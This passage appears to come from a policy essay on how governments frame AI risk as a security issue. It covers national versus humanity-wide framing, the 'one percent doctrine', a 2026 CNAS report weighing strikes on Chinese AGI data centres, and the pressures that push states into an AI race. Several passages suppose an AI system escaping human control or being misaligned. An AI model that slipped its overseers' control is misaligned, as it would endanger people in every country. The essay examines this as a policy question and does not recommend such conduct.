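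Wæver has argued that it is usually better to deal with a problem through ordinary politics, where people can question the evidence and the cost. That advice is less persuasive if the danger could kill everyone and ordinary politics is too slow to prevent it. But emergency powers make mistakes harder to correct, and governments know very little about which AI projects are dangerous.

### Protecting humanity or the nation

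Suppose a Chinese laboratory is close to losing control of a very capable AI system. An American official could call this a Chinese threat to the United States, or a threat to everyone, including the Chinese. Both descriptions would be accurate, but they lead to different policies.

| | If officials say the nation is in danger | If officials say humanity is in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the threat | The rival's project | Any project that nobody can control |
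| Who has to be convinced | One government and its supporters | The rival governments as well |
| Likely exceptional measures | Secrecy, faster development, sabotage or attack | Joint limits, inspections and shared emergency plans |
| What happens to the state's own project | It continues, perhaps with more money | It comes under the same limits |

Someone who speaks for humanity can still favor force, as Yudkowsky does in wanting air strikes on violators. But speaking for humanity makes a state's own project harder to excuse.

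The national version is easier to act on because one government can act alone. If two governments each had a 40% chance of accepting a joint plan and decided independently, there would be only a 16% chance that both accepted it. A frightening accident might convince both at once, which would improve those odds.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde observed that claims about the survival of states and nations succeed more often than claims about humanity as a whole. They thought rivalry was part of the reason, because people feel most loyal to a group when they can compare it with another.

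Buzan and Wæver returned to the problem of scale in *Macrosecuritisation and Security Constellations* (2009). Macrosecuritization is securitization on a scale larger than the state, and it can organize many smaller conflicts. Their main example is the Cold War, when governments treated local wars in Asia and Africa as parts of a single struggle. People can also try to macrosecuritize a physical danger that all countries share, such as nuclear war or climate change. The two kinds can compete, as they did for most of the Cold War, when each superpower feared the other more than it feared the weapons they both held.

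In his 2023 dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, the political scientist Nathan Sears argues that joint action against threats to humanity depends on agreement among the great powers, and that rivalry usually prevents it. Leaders may accept that a danger threatens everyone and still treat it as a matter of national security.

The attempt to put atomic energy under international control is an early example. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could have vetoed punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. Each side saw the other's plan as a bid for advantage. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

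While those talks were going on, Congress passed a law that tightly restricted nuclear information. It ended cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. If governments classified research on controlling AI in the same way, an allied laboratory might not hear about a flaw that its own systems also had.

Rivals have sometimes agreed to limit a shared danger, as when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But manufacturers were developing substitutes for those chemicals, and neither government expected the chemicals to make it the world's leading power. Superintelligence is more like the atomic bomb, because it has no ready substitute and governments may expect it to give them that power.

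### How a small chance became a reason for war

The United States adopted a doctrine of prevention after the September 2001 attacks. The journalist Ron Suskind describes its origin in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

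The 2002 *National Security Strategy* turned a similar idea into policy. It stated that greater threats made inaction riskier, which could justify acting before the time or place of an enemy's attack was known. President George W. Bush's administration called this pre-emption, but much of it was preventive, because the strategy proposed adapting the concept of imminent threat to enemies who might strike with little warning. It also cautioned other countries not to use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression.

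Each step has some logic. If one attack could kill hundreds of thousands of people, waiting for proof is dangerous. Proof may also never come, because terrorists and secretive governments hide what they are doing. But a government that stops asking for proof loses its main way of finding out that it is wrong.

American officials suspected that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, carried out hundreds of inspections and reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003 anyway, and its own investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. A government worried about a rival's AI would have even less evidence to judge by, since inspectors could visit every data centre and still not know whether the AI was under control.

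The response to the original scare was milder than the doctrine. Pakistan had already detained the two best-known scientists, and the CIA director flew there to press for more action. The United States was dealing with a cooperative government in Pakistan and an old enemy in Iraq. Both cases raised a similar fear of vast harm, so hostility seems to have strongly influenced which country the United States attacked.

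In *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), Jessica Stern and Jonathan Wiener compared the doctrine of preventive war with the precautionary principle in environmental policy, under which regulators should act before they have firm evidence of harm. They pointed out that precautions can create new dangers. A preventive war kills people, may help terrorists recruit, and uses money and attention that could go to other threats. They wanted officials to compare these side effects with the expected benefits before acting, much as American agencies do with major regulations.

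The 2003 Iraq war provides several examples. After the invasion, looters reached the country's main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, where inspectors had sealed low-grade uranium, and people living nearby used some of the barrels to store water. North Korea said that April that the war had shown the need for a powerful deterrent. In December, Libya agreed to give up its weapons programmes. Supporters of the war count this as a success, though years of sanctions and talks had also pushed Libya towards the decision.

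### Applying the one percent doctrine to AI

It is reasonable to be concerned about a 1% risk of human extinction, and such a risk would justify spending a great deal on safety research, inspections and emergency plans. But it is a mistake to respond as though the risk were 100%.

Suppose state A thinks there is a 1% chance that state B's project will destroy the future, and that a strike would halve that chance. By the earlier test, *sq* > *w*, A should strike only if doing so adds less than half a percentage point to the risk of a ruinous war. If A follows the doctrine and treats the 1% as a certainty, that limit rises to 50 percentage points, a hundred times the limit based on its actual estimate.

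The doctrine also contradicts itself when both action and inaction are dangerous. If the strike has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, A would have to treat that war as certain too, and call off the strike. If A's own laboratory has a 1% chance of losing control of its AI, A would have to close it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle, which can forbid every option. In practice, a government avoids the contradiction by applying the rule only to dangers from its enemies.

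Many researchers put the risk from AI well above 1%, so a supporter of force may not need the one percent doctrine. Without it, though, the argument depends on the risk estimate and on what a strike would achieve, and critics can dispute both. Under the doctrine, critics would have to show that there was almost no risk, which nobody can do for a technology that does not yet exist.

### The CNAS report on stopping Chinese AGI

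In 2023 Yudkowsky raised the idea of bombing data centres, and Hendrycks and colleagues discussed it in 2025. A report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, drew new attention to the idea in the late summer of 2026. In the report, *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, considers how the United States and China would behave if AGI were imminent or already existed.

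Stokes wanted the government to examine diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military force as ways to stop China from reaching AGI first, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. The military option included bombing the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before China had finished the system. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

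Stokes presented some of these options as riskier than others. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage on how a country that had fallen behind might sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltrating its facilities or hacking. Stokes thought hacking might not provoke large-scale retaliation, because states already regard cyberattacks as fairly normal conduct short of war. Bombing was the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

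Stokes justifies these measures mainly by the concern that a surprise breakthrough, perhaps in robotics, could let China overtake the United States. CNAS also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. That fits a fear of falling behind, since a country would have little reason to copy a system it thought was about to escape human control.

The report lists loss of control as one of five ways AGI could change the balance of power, along with economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities and political effects. This treats an accident partly as something that could weaken or strengthen the United States or China, an approach that does not easily account for possible victims in other countries.

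Parts of the report weaken the case for force. Stokes writes that AGI would not automatically give its owner geopolitical dominance, because the owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength at a reasonable cost. Stokes also doubts that AGI has so far been the main goal of Chinese AI developers. A Chinese lead that may be neither likely nor decisive is a poor reason to risk a nuclear war.

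Headlines such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) made the report sound more warlike than its recommendations are. These include discussing AGI with China through diplomatic channels and running an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. Such an exercise could show that an attack would be disastrous. It would be more useful for addressing loss of control if it also included a scenario in which a Chinese laboratory had lost control of its AI and Beijing wanted help.

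### How critics responded

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking data centres over how China might use them in the future would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers. His criticism applies whether the United States fears that AI will make China more powerful or that China will lose control of it, since China would be equally able to retaliate in either case.

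Guancha accused Stokes of using a hypothetical technology as an excuse to attack civilian infrastructure. It acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but argued that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. The German technology site WinFuture reported in *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) that Chinese state media had likened the idea to terrorism. An AI incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recorded the proposal as a possible source of harm in *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), though the explanation in that entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view.

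A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from the episode that some influential Americans would consider bombing China to protect an American lead, and that an American warning about the safety of Chinese AI might be preparation for an attack. The second conclusion would be especially harmful, because Washington would need Beijing to believe such a warning if a Chinese system really were about to escape.

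Despite the reaction, the two governments agreed to their incident channel three weeks later, so harsh words from a think tank need not end diplomacy. Beijing might find it harder to overlook an official American plan with the same contents.

### Attention, talks and money

Supporters of security framing can cite the talks on AI as evidence in its favor. Researchers from Tsinghua and Brookings held 14 unofficial meetings on AI and international security between October 2019 and June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS. In May 2026 the two presidents agreed to open official talks. Xiao Qian, one of the Tsinghua researchers, observed that public discussion before the summit had been mostly about tariffs, trade and semiconductors. Treating AI as a security issue probably helped persuade the leaders to make time for it alongside those subjects, though its economic importance may have been enough.

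The framing has also kept a government that dislikes regulation paying some attention to control. Although titled *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 recommended investing in understanding and controlling AI systems. The plan argued that the armed forces could not safely use systems whose behaviour they could not predict.

Much more money has gone to military uses of AI than to safety research. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. The same month, Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. The four contracts could be worth about 40 times as much as the fund. This comparison is rough, because it involves two countries and the Pentagon figures are upper limits. Still, it suggests that when governments treat AI as a security issue, they don't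 spend most of the money on safety.

Some security specialists favour cooperation between rivals over putting their own nation first. Greminger (2026), who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues for joint action in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists loss of control alongside terrorism, war between AI powers and tyranny, and concludes that even rivals will probably have to cooperate. Listing these dangers together can help a government see that a measure against one, such as racing to prevent a rival's dominance, may make another worse.

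### Racing, secrecy and military planning

The evidence that security framing encourages racing is stronger. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Combined with rivalry with China, these ideas became a strategy of doing everything possible to stop China from building AGI first. Jason Matheny, who appears in the article, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. People can move from protecting humanity to protecting the nation without changing their forecast, because both concerns rest on the belief that AI could soon be extremely powerful.

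The change is visible in public statements. In November 2023 the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration in Britain that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States refused to sign the joint statement, and Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In July 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period", as Greminger reports.

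The premise of that race is doubtful. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a commentary on LessWrong, says that most experts do not think China is pursuing AGI, and that China's August 2025 plan focuses on spreading AI use through the economy. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) nevertheless describes two barely controlled races, between companies and between the superpowers. As Rendall and colleagues warned, talk of a race could draw China into one.

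A military that thinks it is in a race may accept more risk from its own AI. In March 2026 CNAS quoted a Pentagon strategy in which moving too slowly counted as a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment". In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within about a decade and to disrupt strategic thought immediately and totally. Officers who believe this may not want to wait for more testing.

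In early 2026 the Pentagon also took an exceptional measure against an American company, designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* calls this an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other firms. CNAS attributes the dispute partly to different views about how to deal with unreliable or misaligned AI in military use. Companies will find it harder to raise concerns if they expect punishment for refusing to supply a system they consider unsafe.

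There is less evidence that security framing has increased secrecy. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let outside investigators publish a detailed account within weeks, which would have been unlikely if the agents had belonged to a classified programme. Military planning is hard to assess because governments would keep any serious plan secret. The CNAS report shows that people close to government discuss strikes, but it is not evidence that the Pentagon has prepared any.

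CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises an argument by Daniel Remler, another CNAS researcher, that policymakers should measure the absolute risks of Chinese AI instead of asking who is ahead. This would keep the security framing but drop the focus on competition. It does not put humanity first, because Remler still regards Chinese systems as a threat to the United States. But a government that measured absolute risk would have to notice when an American system had the same flaw as a Chinese one.

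National interest can also support work on control more directly. CNAS expects that as AI becomes more capable, the main limit on its military use will be whether commanders can trust it. A defence ministry therefore has a selfish reason to fund alignment research. Other countries would benefit only if the ministry published its findings, which it would be less likely to do if it thought safer AI would strengthen its rival.
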